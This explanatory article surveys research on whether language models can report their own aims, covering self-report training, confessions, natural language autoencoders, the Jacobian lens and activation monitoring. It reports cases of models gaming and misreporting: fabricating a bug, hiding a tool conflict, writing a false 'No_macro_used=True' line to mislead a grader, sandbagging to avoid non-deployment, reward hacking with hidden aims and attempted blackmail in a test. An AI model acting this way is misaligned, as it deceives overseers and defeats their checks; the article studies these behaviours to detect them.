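Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of choice, such as Macbeth buying a condo or Thor buying a refrigerator. The options differed in five attributes, and each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute. Suppose Macbeth's weight is 60 for quiet and −20 for natural light. A condo that scores 0.9 for quiet and 0.8 for light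 totals 60 × 0.9 − 20 × 0.8 = 38. One that scores 0.5 for quiet and 0.1 for light totals 28, so Macbeth chooses the first.

The researchers fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 50 example choices for each character, without ever showing them the weights. From the models' later choices, the researchers estimated the weights each model had learned. These were close to the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87 (1 is a perfect match and 0 is none). In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The models made no choices in those conversations, so they couldn't work out the weights from what they had chosen.

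Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half the characters and tested them on the other half. They also tested the models on preferences they had not planted, such as which cereal the models thought Jean Valjean would like.

| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked about the planted weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
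| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training on correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Unplanted preferences, before training on reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Unplanted preferences, after training on reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

A correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for about 29% of the variation in the weights, and 0.74 means about 55%. The best result Plunkett and colleagues cite for people is about 0.80. The original models scored near zero, so common sense can't explain the reports of planted weights. It could explain more of the results in the last two rows, because a model's idea of Jean Valjean's taste in cereal is mostly common sense. Some of the improvement in those rows may come from learning to turn common sense into numbers.

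Also in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of broader habits, such as taking risks. The models could then describe the habit although nobody had told them about it. Plunkett and colleagues suggest that the models may have had access to the habit, or that learning to take risks may also have taught them to call themselves risk-takers. Lederman and Mahowald cite later work by Bozoukov and colleagues, who found that a pattern of activations specific to the habit could capture this effect. Such a pattern might make a model both take risks and talk about risk without checking anything about itself.

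The same doubt applies to the planted weights, and Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether their models introspect. Fine-tuning may have produced two separate tendencies, one to choose quiet condos and one to say that quiet matters. People can also know themselves in this way. A woman whose friends have often called her impatient can truthfully say that she is, without noticing any impatience at the time. Likewise, a model trained into a habit of leaving out bad news might report the habit correctly but be wrong that it explains this email, if the model left out the delay for some other reason.

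### Whether an outsider could do as well

Philosophers say that people have privileged access to their own minds, meaning that they can know their mental states in a way nobody else can. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can usually detect without observing their own behavior. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan propose a less demanding standard for models, under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report.

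In their example, a model writes a sentence about elephants, then uses the sentence to judge whether its own temperature was high or low. Temperature controls how random the sampling is. It affects the sentence, which affects the judgement, so a correct answer qualifies.

In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think this standard is too loose. If an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes, the man can correctly say that he has a fever, and the fever caused the reading. But he hasn't introspected, because anyone else could have read the thermometer. They therefore require that a model learn about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less.

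They repeated the temperature test with four models from OpenAI and Google. Whatever the real setting, the models almost always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a factual sentence. The models were also no better at judging their own temperature than other models given the same prompt and sentence, and neither group did better than guessing.

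Temperature is a harsh test because the software applies it after the network has finished computing, so the network doesn't have to represent it. The failure therefore shows little about states that do guide the text. The requirement is still useful, because if a different company's model could explain the omission just as reliably from the manager's notes and the draft, she would gain nothing by asking the model that wrote the email.

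A related test trains one model to predict its own behaviour, trains a second model on the same data, and compares their predictions. Felix Binder and colleagues introduced it in *Looking Inward* (2024), where models predicted properties of their own answers better than other models could. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too, which a memorised self-description would not explain. The model might have worked out its answer internally and reported on the result, which would show what it would do without explaining why.

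The two tests can give different results for the planted preferences. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned nearly the same weights from the same examples, so either could have reported the other's fairly well. The reports therefore show no special access when judged by the comparison between models. But an outsider who had never seen the examples would need to collect dozens of Macbeth's choices and run a statistical analysis, while asking the model takes one question. That difference might be enough to meet Song and colleagues' standard.

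Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, show that a test of introspection may not require access to a model's activations. In earlier experiments, researchers had sorted sentences into two groups according to a model's own activations, shown the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new sentences, which it did well. Singh and colleagues found that simple classifiers given only the words of the sentences did as well or better. When they instead grouped sentences by an arbitrary pattern in the activations that didn't follow the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than if it had always given the more common label.

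They also argue that introspection in a strong sense requires more than privileged access. A language model uses its internal states when it labels a review as positive, but nobody calls this introspection. Like Lindsey, they require the model to represent its state as its own, and they argue that accurate reports alone can't show that it does.

### Finding the reason by experiment

The manager wants to know about reasons that nobody planted in the model. Researchers can find some of these by changing the model's input or activations and recording the effect on the output. They can then use the results as the correct answers when training the model to report its reasons.

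In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer three kinds of question about themselves: what an internal feature responds to, what would happen if researchers replaced an activation, and what would happen if they removed a hint from a multiple-choice question. On the hint task, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B gave the exact right answer about itself 8.9% of the time before training and 83.4% afterwards. A Llama model trained on the same data to answer questions about Qwen reached 58.1%. On questions about replaced activations, Qwen scored 64.0% and Llama 54.1%.

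Li and colleagues conclude that models can draw on privileged access to their own workings. Their feature results suggest that the advantage depends on how similar the explaining model is to the one being explained. Llama 3.1 8B described its own features well, but the slightly older Llama 3 8B did equally well, and both did better than Qwen or the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers gave every explainer the feature as an input, so no model had to find it, and a closely related model could simply read its format. On the hint task, Qwen may have worked out its answer without the hint and compared the two answers, as Binder's models could do. Both abilities are useful, but neither is the same as noticing a reason while acting on it.

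In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. They had an AI investigator pick out surprising behaviour and test explanations for it by editing the prompt. Google's Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared once in 30. Another model turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the request contained the phrase "hooked on being accepted". When "love" replaced "hooked on", the story stayed a comedy.

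Karvonen and colleagues then trained models on yes-or-no questions about such edits, such as "would your description change if the inputs had other names?" The training carried over to new kinds of prompt and to planted hints, which were not in the training data. But a second model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behavior just as well as the first model did, so the researchers found no evidence of privileged access. Claude Opus 4.8 also did about as well as the trained models, although it had no such training and saw only the transcript.

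This conflicts with the result for hints. The reason may be that a model can easily work out a one-letter answer before replying, but would have to work out a whole story to find that "hooked on" spoiled the comedy. If so, explaining an email would be closer to explaining the story.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain in their own words why they had done something, which was harder. The larger of two Qwen models improved from 59% to 68% at attributing its answer to a planted cue, and the smaller one didn't improve. On more varied behaviour, the trained explanations helped weak models predict what the target model would do but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A trainer could easily mistake such detailed explanations for self-knowledge.

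#### Rewarding the mention of a cause

A model's explanation can also leave out something that affected its answer, even when the model has information about that effect. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) addresses this gap in two 8-billion-parameter models. In one illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wants to be helpful. The researchers then insert a word so that Jordan "secretly" stays late, and the answer changes to Jordan wanting to take the credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy. If the word had made no difference, the explanation should leave it out.

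The reward follows directly:

reward = 1 if the explanation mentions the inserted words exactly when they changed the answer, and 0 otherwise

A model that mentions everything gets no advantage, because the researchers balanced the data so that the insertions mattered half the time. They measured success by the correlation between a phrase changing the answer and the explanation mentioning it. This started near zero. With inserted words it rose to 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen, and with added opinions, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", to 0.66 and 0.61. (The paper gives the same two figures for opinions in a different test, so one pair may be a slip.)

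Cheah and colleagues had first trained the models only to answer yes or no when asked whether the phrase had changed their answer. The models learned to do this, but they still wrote in their explanations that the phrase had no effect. Models therefore seem to need separate training to detect an influence and to disclose it.

The disclosure carried over to new sets of questions much better than to new kinds of influence. Llama, trained only on inserted words, scored 0.18 when the influence was someone's opinion, and Qwen showed no such transfer. Karvonen and colleagues describe a similar pattern in work by Peter Hase and Christopher Potts, whose method gained 35 percentage points with planted hints but only 2 on a more general set of questions.

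Cheah and colleagues recorded which phrases changed the original model's answers and kept scoring its explanations against those records as training changed the model. They warn that its decisions may have drifted toward the old records. Suppose the word "secretly" changed the original model's answer, and training teaches the model to mention it. If the word then starts to sway the model more than before, the score goes up because the decision has changed to fit the explanation.

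A trainer may not need an answer key that gives the true reason every time. In *Introspective Coupling* (2026), Zifan Carl Guo and colleagues updated the key at every step of training, so that a chosen share of it agreed with what the model would now do and the rest was wrong. When at least 70% agreed, the model's explanations fitted its current behaviour better than they fitted the original model's. At 60% or less, they fitted neither. This threshold comes from one small model answering questions with hints. The result also suggests that the model had not just memorised a description, which would have gone out of date as the model changed.

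### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that, unlike those above, needs no record of the true cause. After the model answers, it receives a request for a second output, a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone. This score doesn't affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated on a task can keep the reward it got by cheating and earn another for admitting it.

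One user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model couldn't count reliably, so it put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the number was right. This could fool a judge that was also bad at counting. In its confession, the model wrote that it had tried to alternate the lengths and failed.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and didn't confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure appears to include cases in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 40% of all cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to about one violation in nine. OpenAI found that most failures to confess came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't recognised its mistake.

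*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why the model doesn't simply learn to fool the confession judge as well. Suppose a programming task is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests 10% of the time and a trick passes 50% of the time, so the trick earns more reward. If lying about the trick also works 50% of the time, but the model can prove the trick to the judge more often than that, confessing earns more reward than lying. Cheating is usually easy for the model to point out and for the judge to check. In an experiment with a deliberately weak judge, the model got better at fooling the judge about its answers, but its confessions became more accurate, and by the end it admitted almost every failure.

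The argument holds only if the offence is easy to point to. A commenter in the online discussion *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that this won't stay true for long. If a capable model says that its work is fine, or admits only to something minor, checking the confession is as hard as checking the work. Confessions would then help least on tasks that people can't judge for themselves, which is where they are needed most.

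The failure most relevant to intent came in a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model learned that nobody would deploy it if it scored above 50%. Confession training seemed to make its confessions worse on this test. Barak and colleagues read the confessions and found that the model usually admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had intended to stay under the limit. A judge can check a wrong answer against the transcript, but the transcript may not show the model's purpose in giving it.

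A confession about the status email might likewise list "tell the client about anything that affects the schedule" as an objective and report that the draft doesn't meet it, without identifying what the model was aiming for.

It is also unclear whether models use the activations from their own answers when they confess. Barak and colleagues note that models have access to these activations, but much of a confession could come from reading the transcript, which anyone could do. The researchers suggest comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with those about another model's answers. If both kinds of confession were equally accurate, access to the original activations would not be helping.

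### When learning to state a reason changes the reason

OpenAI keeps the two rewards separate so that the confession can't affect the answer's reward. But the same network produces both the answer and the confession, and training on one kind of text can change how it produces another. Anthropic researchers used this effect in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, with a method they call counterfactual reflection training.

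The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through each of 10,000 tasks with a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" To produce good replies, they showed the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave, and had it apply the relevant ones to the task. Then they trained the model to give those replies without seeing the principles. They trained it only on the replies, not on how it carried out the tasks.

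Afterwards they tested the model without interrupting it. In one test, an agent had failed to find a bug, planted one in the code and had to summarise its progress. The average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, where 0 meant admitting the fabrication and 1 meant presenting the bug as real. In another, the model played a professional with hidden instructions to deceive, such as a legal assistant told to exaggerate risks so that clients would pay more. Its deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because it more often refused and told the user about the instructions.

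Training the model on what to say if interrupted also changed what guided it when it wasn't interrupted. The researchers examined this with the Jacobian lens, a tool that shows which words a model's activations dispose it to say. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" were more prominent before the model wrote anything. When the researchers removed the patterns for 176 such words, the fabrication score went back up to 0.22. The untrained model stayed at 0.25 after the same removal, so the removal hadn't just made the model less honest in general. In the deception test, removing 63 patterns raised the score from 0.05 to 0.23, undoing about half the gain.

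Anscombe's example of a shopper and a detective helps distinguish counterfactual reflection training from the earlier methods. Plunkett and colleagues trained a model to report what was driving its choices, like the detective, whose record has to match what the shopper buys. The reflections in counterfactual reflection training are more like the shopper's list, which guides what he buys. They were meant to change what drives the model, so nobody checked whether they described what had been driving it. Similarly, a person who says "I'm going to tell them about the delay" is stating a decision rather than a discovery about herself, and her statement is true because she then acts on it.

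A true report obtained this way describes only the new model. Suppose developers trained the email assistant to say "I leave things out only to save space", and the training also made this true. Its next stated reason might then be faithful, but the manager wouldn't learn from it why the earlier model left out the delay. The training could also change the model's explanations without fully changing its behaviour. The assistant would then give the same reassuring reason even when it was still protecting the client's mood, so the manager couldn't count the reason as evidence either way.

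For some purposes this may be a good trade. Li and colleagues suggest training behaviour to match an explanation when the explanation describes how the model ought to act, and a developer who wants honest emails may care more about changing the model's aim than about documenting the old one. But anyone who uses such training to learn about a model has to measure its choices again afterwards, to see whether the training made the reports more accurate or changed the behaviour to fit them. Researchers could interrupt the reflection-trained Haiku in the cases where it still passed off the planted bug as real. If it admitted what it was doing, the training would have improved its reports as well as its conduct. If it talked about honesty while continuing to deceive, its reflections would be weak evidence of its aims.

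## Reading a model's aims from its internal activity

A model's answer about its aims may not come from whatever produced its output, and training the model to give better answers doesn't fully remove that doubt. Researchers can also read the model's activations instead of asking it. In the status email example, they would record the activations at the point where the email should have mentioned the delay, and look for an aim such as saving words or keeping the client calm. But an activation is a list of thousands of numbers, so they first need a way to translate it.

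In 2026, Anthropic published two tools for reading a model's aims from its internal activity. Natural language autoencoders, published in May, turn an activation into a few paragraphs of English. The Jacobian lens, published in July, turns an activation into a ranked list of single words.

### Turning an activation into text and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who changed the planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" with this method, start with three copies of a language model. They leave one copy, the target, unchanged and record its activations, usually about two-thirds of the way through its layers. Another copy, the verbaliser, receives a single activation where a word of its prompt would normally go, and writes a description of it. The last copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the original activation, z the description and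 R(z) the rebuilt activation, then

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The part inside the average is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers. Training adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor to reduce the loss. The reconstructor learns to match the original activation. Nobody has a correct description to train the verbaliser on, so it learns by trial and error and is rewarded more when its description leads to a better reconstruction.

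To measure progress, the researchers compare the loss with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

variance explained = 1 − loss / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8), and the reconstructor produced (0.8, 0.6). The squared error would be 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. If the average activation were (0.2, 0.4), guessing that average would give a squared error of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. The variance explained for this one activation would be 1 − 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.75. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average scores 0.

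A verbaliser with no preparation writes nonsense, so the researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 read passages of text and list what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the target's activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This brought the variance explained to about 0.3–0.4, and training on the loss then raised it to 0.6–0.8.

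Opus 4.5 never saw the activations, so its summaries were guesses about what a model might be thinking. The finished verbaliser still writes in the style of those summaries, in short paragraphs with headings. It may also still present whatever is in an activation as a thought, as the summaries did.

### Why a good reconstruction can contain false statements

The loss doesn't reward descriptions for being true, or even for being readable English. In some early runs without the example summaries, the descriptions became garbled while the reconstructions improved. The two copies could also develop a private code that looks like ordinary sentences. To check for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the sentences' ordinary meaning.

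A false statement can still help the reconstructor. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser wrongly named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention, but the name still indicated the right subject. When the researchers deleted statements one at a time, removing true ones harmed the reconstruction most, but removing false ones related to the subject harmed it more than removing unrelated ones. The share of false statements stayed roughly the same throughout training.

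The researchers therefore trust general themes more than details, and trust a statement more if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They worked out these rules from statements about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that statements about a model's reasoning could be invented in the same way, and there is nothing to check those against.

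One way around this is to change what the model probably thinks and see whether the descriptions change too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a model's suspicion that it was being tested. When they rewrote test questions to look more like ordinary requests, the descriptions mentioned testing less often or about equally often. When they steered the model toward a state associated with being tested, the descriptions mentioned testing more often.

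The same experiments show that the verbaliser can miss things. In a simulated scenario where the model could blackmail an engineer, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the situation looked like a test. Even the verbaliser's descriptions of tokens next to those remarks didn't mention a test. If the verbaliser can miss a thought that the model is putting into words, the absence of an aim from its descriptions is weak evidence that the model had none.

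### The tool that returned 492

While auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, Anthropic asked it to use a code tool to work out a simple sum. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The user got the right number but would wrongly think the tool had produced it. As with the delay missing from the email, the model could have left out the conflict with or without planning to.

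According to the descriptions, Opus had worked out 491 before calling the tool and went back to that answer when it replied. The descriptions also mentioned deception and something being incorrect, but only at the token where Opus gave the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy as it answered and hadn't planned to deceive anyone.

An attribution graph estimates how much each internal feature contributed to a particular output. In one example, features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem, and a feature for "ends in 92" was active at the tool's result. Both affected the final answer, but the earlier calculation had more influence.

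The graph confirms where 491 came from. It is much weaker evidence about whether the model meant to hide the conflict, since a model could rely on its own calculation and also decide to keep quiet about the tool. The main evidence against a plan is that the descriptions didn't mention deception earlier, but they can miss things.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports a very similar-sounding case from the same audit, in which Opus silently replaced a tool's wrong output with the correct value. The Jacobian lens showed the word "hiding" before the tool had returned anything and "secret" just after the wrong output arrived. "Hiding" can't have referred to an error that hadn't happened yet. The paper links it to the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which presented tool calls as private. "Secret" could have the same source. Researchers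 could test this by removing that instruction. If the model still kept quiet about the error but "secret" no longer appeared, the word had probably come from the instruction and not from a plan to deceive.

An audit of Claude Mythos Preview produced stronger evidence of a deceptive aim. The model was instructed not to use macros in a task, but it used one and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its script. The verbaliser's descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead whoever graded the work. The verbaliser could have fabricated that motive, but the model's behaviour supports it because the false line is hard to explain otherwise.

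### Changing "reward" to "penalty"

In another experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that gave a reward for even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, Opus nearly always gave an even one, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions indicated that the model had recognized which numbers earned a reward, suspected a test, and was still considering both odd and even answers.

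Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took the description of the formula's last character and replaced "reward" with "penalty". They steered the model at that character using the difference between the activations rebuilt from the two descriptions. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when the researchers added a random pattern instead.

This result goes beyond the rhyme experiment, where the edited description contained the word "mouse" and the steering could have just made that word more likely. Here the edit changed only the part of the description about the reward, yet it changed the kind of number the model chose.

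In Davidson's terms, the edit seems to have changed the belief part of a reason, the belief that even numbers earn a reward, and the choice changed with it. This supports the idea that Opus was aiming at reward, although nobody located that aim in its activations.

But the edit may have erased the information about the reward instead of reversing it. Opus would then have gone back to doing what the user asked, which was also to give an odd number. The researchers could test which explanation is right by having the user ask for any number. If the model believed that even numbers carried a penalty, it should mostly choose odd ones. If the edit had only erased the information about the reward, the model should choose as it does without the formula.

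The effect is also fragile. Changing the size of the reward changed how often Opus gave even numbers, and the original behaviour didn't reappear when the researchers tried the prompt through Anthropic's public interface.

### Words a model is poised to say

The Jacobian lens doesn't use a second language model to interpret the activation. It measures which words an activation tends to make the target say, either immediately or later. Researchers work out how a tiny change in the activation at one position would alter the final layer at that position and all later ones. They average this effect over 1,000 prompts:

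J = average of ∂(final activation at position t′) / ∂(activation at position t), for t′ at or after t

The fraction is a table of numbers that gives the change in each part of the final activation for a small change in each part of the earlier one. There is a separate J for every layer. To read an activation h, researchers calculate

word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each token, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Without J, the formula would be the logit lens.

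Averaging over many prompts picks out patterns that make the model likely to say a word in general, rather than activations that lead to the word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. When researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the lens showed "Soccer" before the model answered. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "Rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby.

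These patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations, but they strongly affect what the model reports. The researchers split the activation pattern for a concept into the part the lens can read and the rest, which made up about 93% of the pattern. When they swapped the readable part for another concept's, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

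The lens has also detected apparent plans before they appear in the text. In one session, Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert a fake one. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written anything about deception. This is better evidence of a plan than the reading at 491, because "fake" appeared before the deceptive act.

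Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version called the J++ lens. The original weights every position equally, including some with very noisy effects. The J++ lens groups activations, calculates a separate J for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. In their tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

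### Models trained to have hidden aims

A tool for reading aims is easier to test on a model whose aim is already known. Anthropic trained one on made-up research about reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. According to this research, reward models had odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they included chocolate. Further training taught the language model to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so.

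The Jacobian lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" as the model began its answers, both when someone asked for a banana bread recipe and when someone asked for 17 times 23, where the hidden aim made no difference. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without this training, and the logit lens showed neither word in the trained model.

Anthropic also gave natural language autoencoders to an AI agent investigating a model of this kind, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The agent had to discover why the model behaved oddly, without seeing the training data. Anthropic reports that the agent succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoders and less than 3% without them. The autoencoders helped the agent connect a habit, such as adding chocolate, to the purpose behind it, but didn't help it find many more odd habits.

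The verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden aim, so it had learned about the same fictional research. It might have detected the chocolate in an activation and added the motive from what it had learned in training. This may not matter to an investigator who only wants to know what the model has learned, but showing that the motive produced a particular recipe requires knowing that it was in the activation. A verbaliser copied from an ordinary version of the model would be a useful control.

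The choice of layer also affected the result. Autoencoders trained on activations from just before the middle of the network produced text that mentioned the bias of reward models in general. Text from those trained on later layers often mentioned particular preferences but not the idea that connected them. The general purpose may be easier to read before the model has computed how to act on it.

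Researchers used the lens on another model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. When they asked for a program to validate credit card numbers and started the model's reply with "I", the lens showed "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". For a comparison model, it showed words such as "code" and "request". But the suspicious words were already common at an earlier stage of training, when the model had been trained on documents about cheating but not yet rewarded for cheating. At that stage, the words may have reflected those documents more than any aim of the model.

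### What the outside commentators disputed

Anthropic compared the patterns found by the Jacobian lens to a global workspace. In global workspace theory, people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. The company invited outside researchers to respond. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, generally found the results impressive but disagreed about what they establish.

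The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, pointed out that a language model largely lacks the feedback loops that sustain a thought in the brain. They also wanted evidence that information enters the supposed workspace all at once or not at all. Anthropic then tested blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, while later layers represented one country or the other. The result is relevant to whether models can settle questions internally, although the test involved interpreting a word rather than choosing an action.

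Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and their co-authors accepted that some internal states are available for report and reasoning, but they weren't convinced that these states form a unified stream. Unity also matters for intentions because, on Bratman's account, a person's plans have to fit together. If a model used separate mechanisms for arithmetic and for creative writing, an aim active in one might have no influence on the other.

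Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more interested in whether the lens is useful. Nanda thinks it is good at suggesting explanations of a model's behaviour but less good at confirming them, and expects many false alarms. Nanda was impressed by the results from the model with the hidden reward aim, but warned that such narrow training may keep the trained subject present in a model's internal activity all the time. Hidden aims in ordinary models may therefore be much harder to see.

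Nanda also questioned an experiment in the blackmail scenario. When Anthropic removed patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, compared with none before. Anthropic's explanation is that the model had behaved well partly because it recognised a test. Nanda replied that removing the patterns may simply have stopped the model from writing those words in its reasoning, which would have affected what it did next. Nanda still expects there was some real effect.

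Nanda and two colleagues repeated parts of the work using the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. Several of the main findings replicated at least partly, but those on rhyme planning and arithmetic did not. Nanda said this could be because Qwen is less capable or because the replication contained mistakes. Earlier experiments also found less rhyme planning in open models than in Claude.

### An active concept is not yet an aim

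Suppose one of these tools shows "upset" at the point where the status email should mention the delay. This doesn't establish that the model left out the delay to avoid upsetting the client, because a concept can be active for many reasons, including some that would count against that explanation.

In an experiment described in the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Anthropic gave Claude a passage that implied France without naming it. In some trials Claude was told to name the country, and in others to name a different one. Removing the "France" pattern from the earlier of the layers that the lens can read hardly affected Claude's ability to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. In those trials, Claude had been using the concept to avoid the word, so anyone who saw "France" in the lens and inferred that Claude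 aimed to say it would have been wrong.

A concept can also express an objection that doesn't affect what the model does. Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as improving animal welfare and keeping food cheap, then wrote the start of its answer for it, giving the option it had rejected. The lens showed "BUT" immediately afterwards. The model still argued for the rejected option in 88% of cases. If "BUT" reflected a preference, that preference didn't guide the answer, and Bratman's account requires an intention to guide conduct.

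Some of what guides conduct may not show up in the lens. When researchers changed the pattern for "Spanish" to "French" while Claude was processing a Spanish passage, it told them the passage was in French, but when they had it continue the passage, it wrote in Spanish. The readable pattern controlled Claude's report but not the language it wrote in. If later training had made leaving out bad news a similar habit, that habit could shape the email without any word for it appearing in the lens.

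The lens also doesn't show how the words it lists are related. "Client", "calm" and "delay" could reflect an aim to keep the client calm about the delay, or a belief that the client is calm despite it. Natural language autoencoders produce sentences, which can express the difference, but those sentences may describe a relation that isn't in the model's activity.

Researchers could begin by checking when the "upset" pattern appears. If it appears only after the model has left out the delay, it could be a reaction to the omission. If it appears earlier, they could remove the pattern and generate the email again. If the new email still leaves out the delay, the pattern probably wasn't responsible.

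If the delay reappeared, that still wouldn't show they had found an aim, because removing a belief can also change behaviour. The model may have believed that the client was easily upset and acted on some other aim, such as protecting the manager from complaints. To test whether the model was sparing the client's feelings or avoiding a complaint, the manager could say that a colleague will phone the client first and deal with any bad feeling, but that the client may still complain. The model could still represent the client as easily upset. If it now mentioned the delay, it had probably been trying to spare the client's feelings. If it still left the delay out, avoiding a complaint would be the better explanation.

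### Asking an activation a question

The manager might prefer to ask a direct question about the activation, such as "Was the model trying to keep the client calm?" Researchers have built activation oracles for this, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They train the oracles on cases where the answer is known, for instance because the prompt told the model what to do. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the name and showed that the oracles do better if they are first trained to recover the original text from activations.

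Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift their scores by about 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle made up a story about memorable brand names. An oracle can also build a plausible answer from the question itself. If the manager mentions keeping the client calm, the oracle may agree because many business emails try to do that.

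| Tool | What researchers get | Main risk when looking for an aim |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language autoencoder | Several sentences about one activation | Some of the sentences are made up |
| Jacobian lens | A ranked list of single words | The words don't show whether they describe an aim, a fact or something to avoid |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a chosen question | The question suggests the answer |

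The autoencoder has an advantage over an oracle when nobody knows what to ask. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages written in English. The autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly suggested that the user was a native Russian speaker, well before the model wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. An oracle could have helped only if someone had thought to ask about the user's native language.

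### Use in monitoring

These tools are becoming more important because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has found that the reasoning text of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In the same statement, from 3 December 2026, Lindsey says that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* does not call the Jacobian lens sufficient for such monitoring, because the lens might miss a harmful behaviour that training has made automatic.

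The computation required also limits how widely companies can use these tools. A natural language autoencoder generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token of a conversation becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. The Jacobian lens needs only a small calculation at each layer. A company could use the lens to find suspicious passages and then examine them with the autoencoder.

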